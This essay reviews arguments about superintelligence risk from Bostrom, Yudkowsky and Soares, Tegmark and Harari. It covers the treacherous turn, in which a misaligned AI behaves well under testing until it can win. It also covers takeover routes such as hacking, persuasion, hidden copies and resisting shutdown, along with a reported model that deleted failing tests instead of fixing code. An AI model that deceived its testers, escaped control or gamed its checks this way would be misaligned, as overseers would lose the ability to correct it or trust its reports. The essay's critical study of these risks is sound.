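Bostrom argues that testing a machine while it is still weak may not show how it will behave once it is powerful. His example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as doing so gets it more digits. Once it has the opportunity to destroy the human species and expects more digits from doing so, its behaviour takes "a sinister turn", even though its goal is the same.

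A machine that understood its position would foresee that its makers would retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaved early, so it would have reason to behave well. A kind machine and a patient, hostile one would then leave the same record. Suppose an overseer thinks there is an even chance that a machine's goals are bad. If every bad machine would pass the tests, as every good one would, a pass leaves the chance at 50 per cent. If half of the bad machines would fail, a pass lowers it to about 33 per cent.

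The strength of the treacherous turn argument depends on how well a misaligned AI can hide its aims, and a weak AI should be bad at this. It would have to understand that people were testing it, plan for a distant future and never make a mistake, all before it was clever enough to win. Some misaligned AIs would also act too soon. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* allows that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected stronger rivals to come along later. The attempt would warn people, but the same essay argues that an AI that will probably fail is still a poor test of one that will probably succeed.

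### What Yudkowsky and Soares change

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it would pursue that goal. If they made it by copying a human brain, it might inherit human motives. If neither applied, one could still predict that it would pursue objectives that are useful for any goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods don't allow designers to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

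Yudkowsky and Soares title one of their chapters "Grown, Not Crafted", and their *Resources for Chapter 2* describes AIs as unlike handcrafted software, even though AIs are code running on computers. In traditional software, a programmer writes each instruction and can usually find the line that caused a fault. The developers of a modern AI system start with billions of numbers that do nothing useful. A training procedure measures how far the system's output is from what the developers want, adjusts each number to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting system can write an essay, but nobody wrote a rule for essays, and nobody can tell from the numbers what, if anything, the system is trying to do.

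Training rewards what a system does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Soares, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, uses human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, but it gave their descendants a taste for sugar and sex rather than a wish to spread genes. Those tastes helped spread genes at the time, but people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy the tastes without that effect. By the same reasoning, a system that developers train to be helpful may end up wanting something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

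The change also weakens Bostrom's remark that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would be easier to build than one with human values. That is true if programmers write the goal into the code. But a company that trains a system on human writing can't easily give it either kind of goal, and the goals it ends up with may be complicated and partly human.

The book concludes, in a sentence quoted by *IABIED Book Review*, that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This claim is conditional and gives no date. It allows that people could build a safe superintelligence in some other way, after learning much more. Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as nearly certain if their conditions are met, whereas Bostrom had treated it as a serious possibility.

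### Where the near-certainty comes from

The fact that AI systems are grown does not by itself explain the extra confidence. It implies that developers do not know what goals their systems will end up with, but the result could still be good. To conclude that disaster will follow, Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that almost none of the possible goals would allow people to live well, and that people will not get a second attempt.

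They defend the first of these in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They argue that keeping people flourishing is almost never the most efficient way to solve a problem, so a superintelligence would do it only if it cared about exactly that. *But why would the AI kill us?* concedes that horses outlived their economic use because some people like them, but getting an AI to like people in that way is the unsolved problem.

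They also don't think that an approximately good AI would produce an approximately good future. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this outcome, because engineers who could get that close could presumably add the missing value too, but it shows how one omission could spoil the future despite the AI's other values.

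Suppose instead that an AI cared about people slightly and spent a billionth of the universe on giving free people what they want. That would be ample for them to live pleasantly. The authors reply that "what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

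These cases show that a crude version of concern could go badly. They are weaker evidence that concern will almost certainly go badly, because anyone can list bad readings of a phrase, and the length of the list doesn't measure how likely a trained system is to adopt them. A system that has learned from human conversation usually picks out the ordinary meaning. The authors would answer that understanding what people mean is different from caring about it, which repeats Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and goals. But this answer leaves open the question of what training makes a system care about.

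Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, doubts that strange motives have to lead to disaster. He asks for enough control over an AI's motives and options to use its work safely, which is a less demanding standard than a machine to which people could hand the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They write that an AI's willingness to let people correct it would matter more in practice than perfect values, but they expect that willingness to be hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. *Foom & Doom 2*, also by a pessimist, argues that Yudkowsky goes too far on the analogy with evolution and the narrowness of the target.

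The argument depends at least as much on the other claim, that people get one attempt. Developers have to align an AI (get its goals to fit human interests) before it can kill them, and the alignment has to hold once it can. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky called failure on "the first really dangerous try" fatal.

In the online discussion of MIRI's statement *The Problem*, Yudkowsky compares the situation to raising a dragon in a city. What people learn from the harmless baby dragon has to work the first time on an adult that can defeat the army. He argues that the problem is the same whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred, each with a confident owner. One critic answers that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. The critic argues that new conditions are dangerous only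 if they differ in a way that matters, so Yudkowsky has to say which differences would make a safe system fail.

Yudkowsky replies with an example in which two dozen things change between the stage at which failures are visible and the stage at which they are fatal. Careful researchers notice early signs of 12 and foresee another 6 by thinking hard, which leaves 6 surprises. He does not give survival probabilities, but as an illustration, if each surprise independently has a 50 per cent chance of being harmless, everyone survives with a probability of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the figure is about 74 per cent. His confidence therefore depends almost entirely on a judgement about how often an unforeseen change would be deadly, and that judgement does not follow from the dragon analogy or the number of changes.

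The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom a participant in the same discussion quotes, accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the idea that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. The more they can learn from these, the less blind the critical try would be.

Another participant argues that if AIs of roughly human ability existed for three years before anything vastly superior, researchers could put them to work on safety, and he thinks a takeover would then be about a third as likely. Yudkowsky doubts that a few more years would be enough, and he expects companies to use them badly. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but denies that Yudkowsky has shown it to be more than 98 per cent likely. This criticism seems right, because his arguments give good reasons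 for alarm but much weaker reasons for a probability that high.

### Whether trained systems have stable goals

The argument so far assumes that a superintelligence would have goals. Quillette's essay denies that software seeks anything, because programmers put the goals in and nothing in executable code is equivalent to desire. It cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who mocked researchers for labelling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing the label. But this objection fits software that people write line by line better than systems they train, and the argument doesn't require a machine to feel desire. A chess program beats nearly everyone without feeling anything about winning. The essay grants that Bostrom's machine needs no feelings, but doubts that it could be truly creative without them.

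A more serious objection is that trained systems may have no stable goals. They might pursue different aims in different conversations, depending on what the user asks. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) notes that Bostrom supposes a superintelligence could have final goals that are stable and strong enough to override everything else. An agent without such goals has nothing to protect from change and little reason to behave well for years in preparation for a coup. Much of the argument from instrumental convergence, and all of the argument for a treacherous turn, would then lose a premise they need.

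MIRI replies that a superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour. One reason to expect this is that companies want agents that finish long and difficult jobs, which an agent that gives up at the first obstacle can't do. But persistence within a job differs from having a goal about the whole future that lasts from one job to the next, and demand for persistence is only an indirect reason to expect such a goal.

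In 2025 and 2026, AI companies reported that some of their systems had cheated on tests and that some of their agents had gone beyond the limits their developers had set. In the discussion of *The Problem*, Yudkowsky cites a model from Anthropic's Sonnet series that deleted the software tests its code failed instead of fixing the code. Such behaviour makes it hard to deny that these systems sometimes pursue an aim by means nobody wanted, and it supports the claim that training does not reliably instil what developers intend. It is much weaker evidence for a hidden, lasting goal, because a system that cheats to complete its task may have no goal beyond the task. People caught these cases, which is encouraging about their ability to find bad behaviour in present systems, but how much they have missed is unknown.

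### Whether people could stop in time

Other critics accept for the sake of argument that a superintelligence might be dangerous, but reply that people would have several chances to prevent the disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect versions of this reply and call it the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, the disaster would happen only if people built the machine, then gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and failed to turn it off.

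One version comes from the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips. It would therefore protect humanity, much as humans have reason to protect the plants that make oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an attack and switch the computers off. (By 2023 he thought that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.)

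Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence offer little protection. The machine could earn money on financial markets, talk people into helping it and break into military networks through unknown flaws in their software. It could store copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would do great damage. Its dependence on people would also be temporary. The machine would have a reason to keep them only until robots could do their work, and if it foresaw this, it would have a reason to bring that about sooner.

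These replies depend heavily on the definition of superintelligence. An intellect that exceeds people in virtually every domain is by definition better than them at persuasion and hacking, but that does not mean it could persuade anyone of anything. Some networks have no outside connection to break in through, and factories take time to build however clever the planner is. The later checkpoints could therefore slow a real machine down, particularly one only somewhat more capable than people, but it would be unwise to rely on them against a machine far more capable than everyone guarding them.

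Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the checkpoint that comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that the next system would be dangerous and then agree not to build it. Both are difficult, because new abilities can appear without warning, researchers still understand little of what happens inside their models, and competition rewards those who play down the risk. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined it. The firms were responding to an outside group's request when most of them still considered the danger hypothetical. They might respond differently to a danger they had seen in their own systems.

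The psychologist Steven Pinker put the checkpoints argument most briefly when he said of an all-powerful doomsday computer, "don't build one". He offers this advice as a reason not to worry. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice, but they worry because every company and government able to build a superintelligence would have to follow it. MIRI holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy could still avert the catastrophe.

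## Tegmark: life that designs itself, and a choice among futures

Yudkowsky and Soares leave humanity one decision, whether to build a superintelligence at all. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts by asking the wider question of what sort of future people want. Tegmark (2017) put that question to a general audience in *Life 3.0*, and he has since become a leading campaigner for a ban on superintelligence.

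### Three stages of life

Tegmark defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. In *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, a book extract in Scientific American, he explains that living things copy information, not matter. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it creates no new atoms but arranges existing ones in the same pattern. He calls a creature's body its hardware, and the knowledge and procedures that guide its behaviour its software. He then classifies life by how much of each it can design.

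- Life 1.0: evolution shapes both body and behaviour. Many bacteria swim towards sugar by a simple rule (if there is less sugar than a moment ago, change direction), but no bacterium ever learns the rule, because it comes with the DNA.
- Life 2.0: evolution shapes the body, but individuals learn much of their behaviour. Humans are the main example.
- Life 3.0: life designs its body as well as its behaviour.

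Learning matters so much because DNA can store little information. By Tegmark's figures, human DNA stores about a gigabyte, while the connections in an adult brain store about 100 terabytes, 100,000 times as much. A baby could not be born speaking English, because the language and everything else an adult knows would not fit in DNA. Learning is also quicker than evolution. Bacteria take generations to develop resistance to an antibiotic, while a girl who discovers that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once.

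The definition allows Life 3.0 to be biological. People who could grow themselves larger brains would qualify, so the category includes many of the posthumans whom More and Kurzweil hoped for. Tegmark suggests that today's humans, with their pacemakers and artificial knees, might count as Life 2.1. He expects progress in AI to bring Life 3.0, and reports that many researchers think it could arrive within the century.

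Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, objects that a thermostat would count as alive under this definition and that a bacterium might not. But bacteria replicate and thermostats don't, so the definition gets both cases right. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, objects more persuasively that the scheme depends on the complete separation of hardware and software found in present-day computers. Brains have no such separation, because learning physically changes the connections between neurons. Someone who learns French alters her own hardware a little, which makes the step from 2.0 to 3.0 look like a matter of degree. Tegmark grants that the boundaries are fuzzy. The scheme usefully describes what different creatures can change about themselves, but it gives no reason to think the third stage must come.

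### From memory to minds

Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", as quoted in the sive.rs reader's notes on *Life 3.0*. Much like Bostrom's definition, this leaves out consciousness and doesn't specify which goals. It also doesn't specify what the intelligent thing is made of, an omission Tegmark defends with an argument he calls substrate independence.

The argument begins with memory. Anything can store information if it stays in one of several states until something changes it. A coin on a table stores one bit, because it remains heads or tails until somebody turns it over. A computation turns one memory state into another, and very simple parts can do this. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, and gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. If both inputs carry the same signal, the gate reverses it. If a second gate reverses the output of the first,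 the pair gives 1 only when both original inputs are 1, which is the logical "and". Enough NAND gates can compute any function that a finite table of inputs and outputs can describe. Alan Turing showed that any machine with a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Both results hold whatever the parts are made of.

Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, compares computation with sound. Physicists can work out how a sound wave bends through a doorway without knowing what air consists of, because the only property of air in the wave equation is the speed of the wave. A wave needs some material to travel through, but most of the material's details are irrelevant. The same is true of computation, which is why engineers could keep replacing the technology inside computers while the software stayed the same. Tegmark says the cost of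 computing has fallen by a factor of a million million million since his grandmothers were born, which is about sixty halvings.

Tegmark concludes that intelligence doesn't require flesh, blood or carbon atoms. He also thinks that consciousness is the way information feels when it is processed in certain complex ways, and that it too wouldn't depend on the physical material. He admits that nobody yet knows which kinds of processing would produce it.

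Moravec assumed something like this in his story of the brain surgeon. Tegmark's steps establish the claim for computation, but to extend it to minds he also needs the premise that thinking is computation, which many scientists and philosophers dispute. Impett also seems right that Turing's result has no bearing on whether a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia instead of by touching things. If a program for general intelligence exists, silicon can in principle run it, but Turing's proof doesn't help anyone find that program.

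### The Omega Team

*Life 3.0* opens with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. The team has built an AI called Prometheus, which is still poor at many things but very good at programming AI systems. The Omegas chose that skill because they believe Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. They switch Prometheus on at nine o'clock one Friday morning. By ten o'clock it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall its tenth version can do about half the kinds of small job listed on Amazon's online marketplace for casual work. Prometheus earns more than two dollars for every dollar the team spends on rented computers.

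The Omegas worry constantly that Prometheus will escape. They keep it off the internet and turn down the enormous profits from computer games, because games would run on customers' machines and they couldn't be sure what Prometheus had hidden in the code. They make films instead, which are safer, and within three months their animation company takes in over $100 million a day. Firms they secretly own then sell new batteries and cancer drugs. Their news channels win the public's trust and use it to calm old conflicts, and parties with their slogans win elections in one country after another. Eventually an alliance they control does most of what governments used to do.

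The machine never rebels in the story, although Impett notes that Tegmark thinks it would eventually escape. A few people use it to take over the world, and most voters tell pollsters that life is getting better, but they don't know who governs them. The story ends with the question of what the Omegas plan to do next. Tegmark then asks readers whether something like this could happen and whether they would want it to. To answer the second question, readers have to decide whether peace and better schools make up for a government that nobody knowingly chose.

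The story is much less useful as evidence of what AI could do. It assumes that one team gets far ahead of everyone else in a weekend and keeps this secret for years. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Vinge's singularity on the Extropians' list, finds this implausible. He points out that human students mostly learn particular skills and are notoriously bad at applying them elsewhere, so an AI that first became generally clever and then picked up any trade from modest data would learn very differently from people. Tegmark calls the speed of such a takeover a major controversy, and later in his book he considers slower changes and worlds with several competing AIs.

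### Twelve outcomes without probabilities

The fifth chapter of *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible outcomes over the next ten thousand years. The table draws on *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of them written for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

| Outcome | Who rules | Do humans survive? | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace | Yes | Live beside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
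| Benevolent dictator | One AI, openly | Yes | Obey strict rules that most people welcome |
| Egalitarian utopia | No single ruler; nobody owns property | Yes | Live on a guaranteed income beside cyborgs and uploads |
| Gatekeeper | Mostly humans; one AI blocks any other superintelligence | Yes | Use helper robots, while technology stays limited for ever |
| Protector god | A hidden AI | Yes | Feel in control of their lives; many doubt that the AI exists |
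| Enslaved god | The humans who confine the AI | Yes | Use its inventions for good or ill |
| Conquerors | AI | No | Die by a method they don't understand |
| Descendants | AI | No | Bow out gracefully, proud of the machines as their heirs |
| Zookeeper | One AI | Some | Live like zoo animals and lament it |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Yes | Live under watch, with some AI research banned |
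| Reversion | Humans | Yes | Live without modern technology, in the style of the Amish |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No | Kill themselves off, for instance by nuclear war, before superintelligence exists |

Humanity disappears in three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, and in one of those three superintelligence is never created. Some of the pleasant outcomes closely resemble unpleasant ones. An AI rules in both "benevolent dictator" and "zookeeper", but people feel very differently about living under it. Tegmark calls "conquerors" and "descendants" remarkably similar, because they differ only in how the last human generations are treated. He asks how those generations could know that their robot heirs weren't just pretending to share their values. Hanson replies that he has no such guarantee about his own children.

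Tegmark attaches no probabilities to the twelve futures. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) argues that people should decide what future they want and then try to bring it about, rather than asking "what will happen?" as if the future were already fixed. The survey asked readers which outcome they preferred, who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and whether they wanted life to spread into the cosmos. The published results covered the first 14,866 people to answer. Because they chose to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI, their answers are a poor guide to what the public wants.

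The method is good at exposing disagreements that vague words conceal. Two people who both want "safe superintelligence" may find that one would accept a benevolent dictator and the other would rather live like the Amish. But people also need to know which futures they can reach, and how long each would last. Tegmark doubts that some would last. He asks why the several superintelligences in the libertarian utopia would stay in balance for thousands of years instead of merging or giving way to the smartest. He also fears that if rival groups of humans each had an enslaved god, whoever thought theirs was stronger might strike first. These are judgements of likelihood, even without numbers, and they ought to affect the choice. Someone whose favourite future would probably collapse into war should perhaps work for their second favourite.

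### From scenarios to a prohibition

Tegmark was already trying to influence the outcome through the Future of Life Institute (FLI) when he wrote the book. In January 2015 the institute brought together AI researchers and people who worried about the long-term risks at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter published around the same time called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed another of the institute's letters, which opposed autonomous weapons. *Life 3.0* ends with "The Tale of the FLI Team", about a real counterpart to the secretive Omegas.

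In March 2023 the Institute went beyond asking for research and called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, it asked laboratories to spend the time developing shared safety rules that independent experts would audit, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory joined the pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

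The next request had no time limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both:

1. broad scientific consensus that people will do it safely and controllably, and
2. strong public buy-in.

A six-month pause ends whether or not anyone has made progress, but the Statement's ban would stay until those who want to build a superintelligence have convinced both scientists and the public. Requiring public agreement makes the question of *Life 3.0* a political test, since the public could refuse a superintelligence that every expert thought safe.

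The signatories were an unusual mixture. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates, and the total number of signatories later passed 71,000. The Institute's own polling found that 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent favoured the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. That is encouraging for the campaign, but a sponsor's poll on an unfamiliar subject doesn't show how people would vote once a ban had drawbacks.

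Tegmark also wanted the Statement to separate two camps among those who worry about AI safety, which he describes in a post reproduced in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*. One camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, while the other doesn't want a race at all. In 2023, people from both camps and leaders of the big AI companies had signed a short statement on extinction risk. Tegmark says he offered the 2025 Statement to the head of every leading American AI company, and none signed.

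Many people asked Tegmark why the Statement doesn't define its terms as a law would. He answers that details come after political will, and that legislators agreed to ban child pornography before they settled who counts as a child. The comparison is limited because legislators already knew of actual cases, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and a company could claim to be stopping just short of that while it built something very dangerous.

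A ban also recalls one of the bleaker futures in the table, "1984", in which a surveillance state forbids certain AI research for ever. Tegmark's ban could end, and he compares the rules he wants with those of the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a medicine off the market until it passes clinical trials. But a regulator can inspect a pill before anyone sells it. If the danger from an AI system begins with its training, inspectors would need to see inside laboratories in every country capable of training one, and the Statement does not specify how much surveillance that would take.

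In January 2026 Tegmark discussed these questions with Harari, who worries above all about the loss of human authority, at an event in Davos during the World Economic Forum. They distinguished racing to build powerful tools that people can control from racing to build a successor that people can't control. They also warned against accepting an AI as a boss on the grounds that it would be a nice one. A nice AI boss had been one of the options on Tegmark's list in 2017. The remedies they discussed included binding safety standards like those in other industries and refusing to grant AI systems legal personhood. The following month, after an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, and urged lawmakers to write the limits into law.

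His politics have changed more than his uncertainty about the technical problem. In the book he wrote that nobody knew how to build a self-improving AI that would keep human-friendly goals for ever, or whether it was possible. In his post about the two camps he still calls it controversial whether a superintelligence could ever meet proper safety standards, but he now treats that doubt as grounds for a ban.

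### Who gets to choose

Tegmark ends the Omega story by telling his readers "It's a tale for us to write", but people want different things, and some have far more power than others. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, calls the book remarkably pragmatic in many respects but thinks it treats ethics selectively and superficially. According to Grba, Tegmark mentions obstacles to giving an AI even "kindergarten ethics" and admits that human goals conflict, but never discusses the biological, political and economic roots of the conflict. Grba adds that Tegmark doesn't say that an honest conversation about AI ethics would have to deal with present inequalities of power.

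Tegmark also discusses present harms. Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017) describes a chapter on automated weapons, lost jobs and racial bias in software that courts use. He asks whether one person or group should decide a superintelligence's goals, and says that people must settle this before anyone builds one. The plot of the Omega story depends on inequality. The poorest half of the world's people had earned only about 4 per cent of global income, so the Omegas could win their votes with a modest share of the Omegas' profits.

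Grba is closer to being right about depth. Tegmark suggests a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, but Hanson points out that he doesn't consider which level of government would pay it, or whether that government could get at the wealth the machines produce. If the owners and the data centres are in one country and the unemployed are in another, the proposal fails where their interests conflict. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) develops the political side further with a thought experiment in which engineers have solved the technical problem of giving machines the intended goals. Competition still favours firms that put growth first, and the result could be disastrous for nearly everyone, including the rich.

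The objection also applies to the twelve outcomes, most of which treat humanity as a single group. In "Enslaved god", only the few people who hold the AI captive are in charge, and everyone else might be better off under the "benevolent dictator". The Statement's demand for public buy-in partly answers the objection, because it gives people outside the laboratories a veto. But it doesn't specify which public has to agree, or what happens if Americans approve of a superintelligence that most of the world does not want.

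## Harari: the end of humanism and the loss of human authority

Tegmark asks what kind of future people want, which assumes that they will go on making such decisions. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari doubts that they will. In *Homo Deus* (Hebrew 2015, English 2016), he describes how people could hand their decisions to computer systems one at a time, with a sensible reason each time, until human wishes counted for very little. This could happen without a superintelligence, and the systems would not need goals of their own.

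### From God to feelings to data

Harari's argument starts in biology. He defines an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for calculating, solving problems or reaching decisions, and he believes the life sciences have shown that organisms are algorithms. A baboon that sees bananas near a lion has to weigh the food against the danger. It feels the result of this calculation, which natural selection has tuned, as hunger and fear. In a passage that the blog post *On Dataism* reproduces, Harari adds that ancestors whose feelings misled them did not pass on the genes behind those feelings.

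Next, he argues that intelligence is separating from consciousness. For most of history only conscious beings could drive, play chess or diagnose an illness, so employers had to hire somebody with feelings. Computers can now do such work and, as far as anyone knows, they feel nothing. Employers pay for the work, not the feelings that accompany it. A taxi passenger, for example, gains nothing from the driver's enjoyment of the sunset.

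Some of these systems may come to know people better than people know themselves. In a talk transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), Harari illustrates this with how people choose books. A medieval reader asked a priest, who recommended the Bible. A modern reader wanders round a bookshop and follows her instincts. Amazon recommends books based on what she and millions of others have liked, and its Kindle records which pages she reads slowly and where she gives up. With face recognition, the device could also detect when she laughed, and with sensors on her body it could measure how each sentence affected her blood pressure. She would soon forget most of *War and Peace*, but Amazon would keep a record of all her reactions to it. It could then advise her on what to study, whom to date and how to vote.

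Harari sees the same sequence in the history of authority. In medieval Europe, authority came from God. Humanism, as he uses the word, moved it to human feelings and free choices, so voters decide who governs and the customer is always right. "Dataism" moves it again, to data and whatever can process it. *More Than Human*, in The American Scholar, quotes the book's definition of dataism as the belief that "the universe consists of data flows" and that a thing's value is its contribution to data processing.

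Harari thinks free will is a myth, but that humanism's advice to follow your heart was good as long as no outsider could see into it. Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will* says this is changing because revolutions in biology and computing are merging, which may produce algorithms that advise people better than their own feelings do. In *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, Harari (2016) thinks this has already happened in medicine. His example is the actress Angelina Jolie, who learned from a genetic test in 2013 that she carried a dangerous mutation. She had preventive surgery although she did not feel ill.

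Harari uses the word "algorithm" too loosely. Thornhill (2016), in *Planet of the apps*, repeats Harari's description of *Homo sapiens* as the smartest algorithm on the planet. In computing, an algorithm is a procedure that someone could write down and a machine could follow. Scientists can simulate a storm on a computer, but that doesn't make the storm an algorithm. Even if every process in the brain follows rules, Amazon may not be able to work out those rules from a reader's pulse. Harari can reply that Amazon only has to predict the reader's choices better than she can, just as a doctor can estimate the risk of a stroke without simulating the patient. That is a better argument, but it doesn't need the claim that organisms are algorithms.

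The step from good advice to dataism is harder to defend. Jolie used a statistical estimate because she wanted to live. A reader who takes Amazon's advice because she expects to enjoy the book still judges it by her own enjoyment. In both cases the computer measures or predicts something, but human feelings remain the standard. Full dataism drops that standard, and Harari gives much less reason to expect people to do so. His argument does support the more modest worry that people who always follow advice may lose the ability to judge it, and Amazon has an interest in selling them things.

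### The useless class

Harari expects governments and employers to need people less, and that need might have kept people safe even after they handed over their decisions. In the Carnegie Council talk, he points out that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools and hospitals for the masses, because they needed healthy soldiers and workers. He thinks armies have already shifted to small professional forces, drones and cyber warfare. If the civilian economy also stops needing most people, they will belong to what he calls the useless class (useless to states and employers, not worthless), with no military or economic usefulness "and, therefore, also no political power".

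The usual reply is that new jobs will appear, as they did when farm workers moved into factories. Harari answers that new jobs help only if humans do them better than computers. He adds that the earlier moves were from one low-skill job to another, but a supermarket cashier who loses her job at 45 will find it much harder to become a software engineer. He isn't very worried about Sweden, which could tax its companies and pay people an income, but he doubts that the United States would tax Google to support textile workers in Bangladesh. Hanson found a similar gap in Tegmark's proposal for a basic income.

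Harari also expects a split between enhanced and unenhanced people. Kings were wrong to believe they were naturally superior to peasants, but bioengineering and links between brains and computers could make such a belief true, and the rich could become a biological caste that the rest could never catch up with. More and Kurzweil welcomed these technologies. Harari agrees with them that *Homo sapiens* will very likely disappear within a century or two by upgrading itself, but he considers hopes of eternal youth in this century premature. The American Scholar's reviewer reports his argument that medicine has so far saved people from early death without lengthening the natural lifespan.

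Harari covers history quickly, and Foresight International calls his account of humanity's effect on the planet "hugely reductive". His claim about armies also looks weaker than it did in 2017, since Russia and Ukraine have mobilised hundreds of thousands of ordinary people for their war. States also care for people who aren't useful to them. Many countries ended conscription but kept their public hospitals, and they pay pensions to people who will never work again. Harari could answer that those countries still needed workers, and that pensioners vote and have children who pay taxes. No rich country has yet had to decide how to treat a majority it didn't need, so history can't settle the question.

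Harari says he isn't predicting any of this. *A Glimpse into a Possible Future* (2017) quotes his statement that AI and biotechnology do not dictate a single outcome, and that readers should take his scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies". Publishers Weekly's short review of *Homo Deus* notes the disclaimer but objects that he then "builds a strong case for a very specific outcome". The objection is fair, because Harari goes beyond listing possibilities when he calls the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "very likely", even if he hopes the warning will help people avoid his other scenarios.

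### From systems that know to systems that act

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari focuses less on what computers know about people and more on what computers do. He argues that AI, unlike a printing press, which can't choose which books to print, is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself, and that this makes it an agent and not a tool. One of his main examples is Facebook in Myanmar. The company set its algorithms the goal of keeping users engaged, and they learned that outrage worked. Harari says that the algorithms, and not any manager, chose to spread posts that stirred up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in the years when the army drove hundreds of thousands of them out of the country.

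He also suggests reading "AI" as "alien intelligence", because these systems reach their decisions in ways foreign to human minds. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in one game it played a move that experts at first took for a mistake. The word "alien" fits AlphaGo, which learned much of its game by playing against itself, better than it fits a system trained on human writing.

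Harari took the argument further in a talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). A person decides whether to use a knife for salad or for murder, he said, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". He argued that humans took over the world because words let them persuade millions of strangers to cooperate, and that AI is now mastering words. From this he concluded that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law, books and religion. Judaism, for example, gives ultimate authority to words in books, and an AI can remember all the Jewish books, which no rabbi can. He expects something similar in finance, where in ten years people may understand the system no better than a horse understands money when it sees its owner exchange it for a few gold coins.

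The slogan about words wrongly equates skill with authority. A clerk may know the law better than the judge, but only the judge's ruling binds anyone, because the state enforces it. Likewise, an AI that drafts perfect contracts has no power over the courts unless people give it that power.

At Davos, Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, meaning entities that can own property and bring lawsuits. Companies already have this status, as do rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but humans make the decisions for all of them. An AI could soon manage a bank account and file a lawsuit itself. If the United States granted AIs legal personhood, other countries would have to admit companies with no human in charge or cut themselves off from part of the American economy. Harari said bots have acted as persons on social media for at least ten years.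 This part of the talk is the most useful because governments can act on it without first deciding whether machines think.

Harari's point depends on agency only in the thin sense that a system selects actions nobody specified. Critics can object that "agent" is the wrong word, because Facebook's managers chose the goal of engagement and could have changed it, and blaming an algorithm lets them off lightly. But calling a system an agent need not excuse its owner, who can be responsible for what it does as an employer can be for what an employee does.

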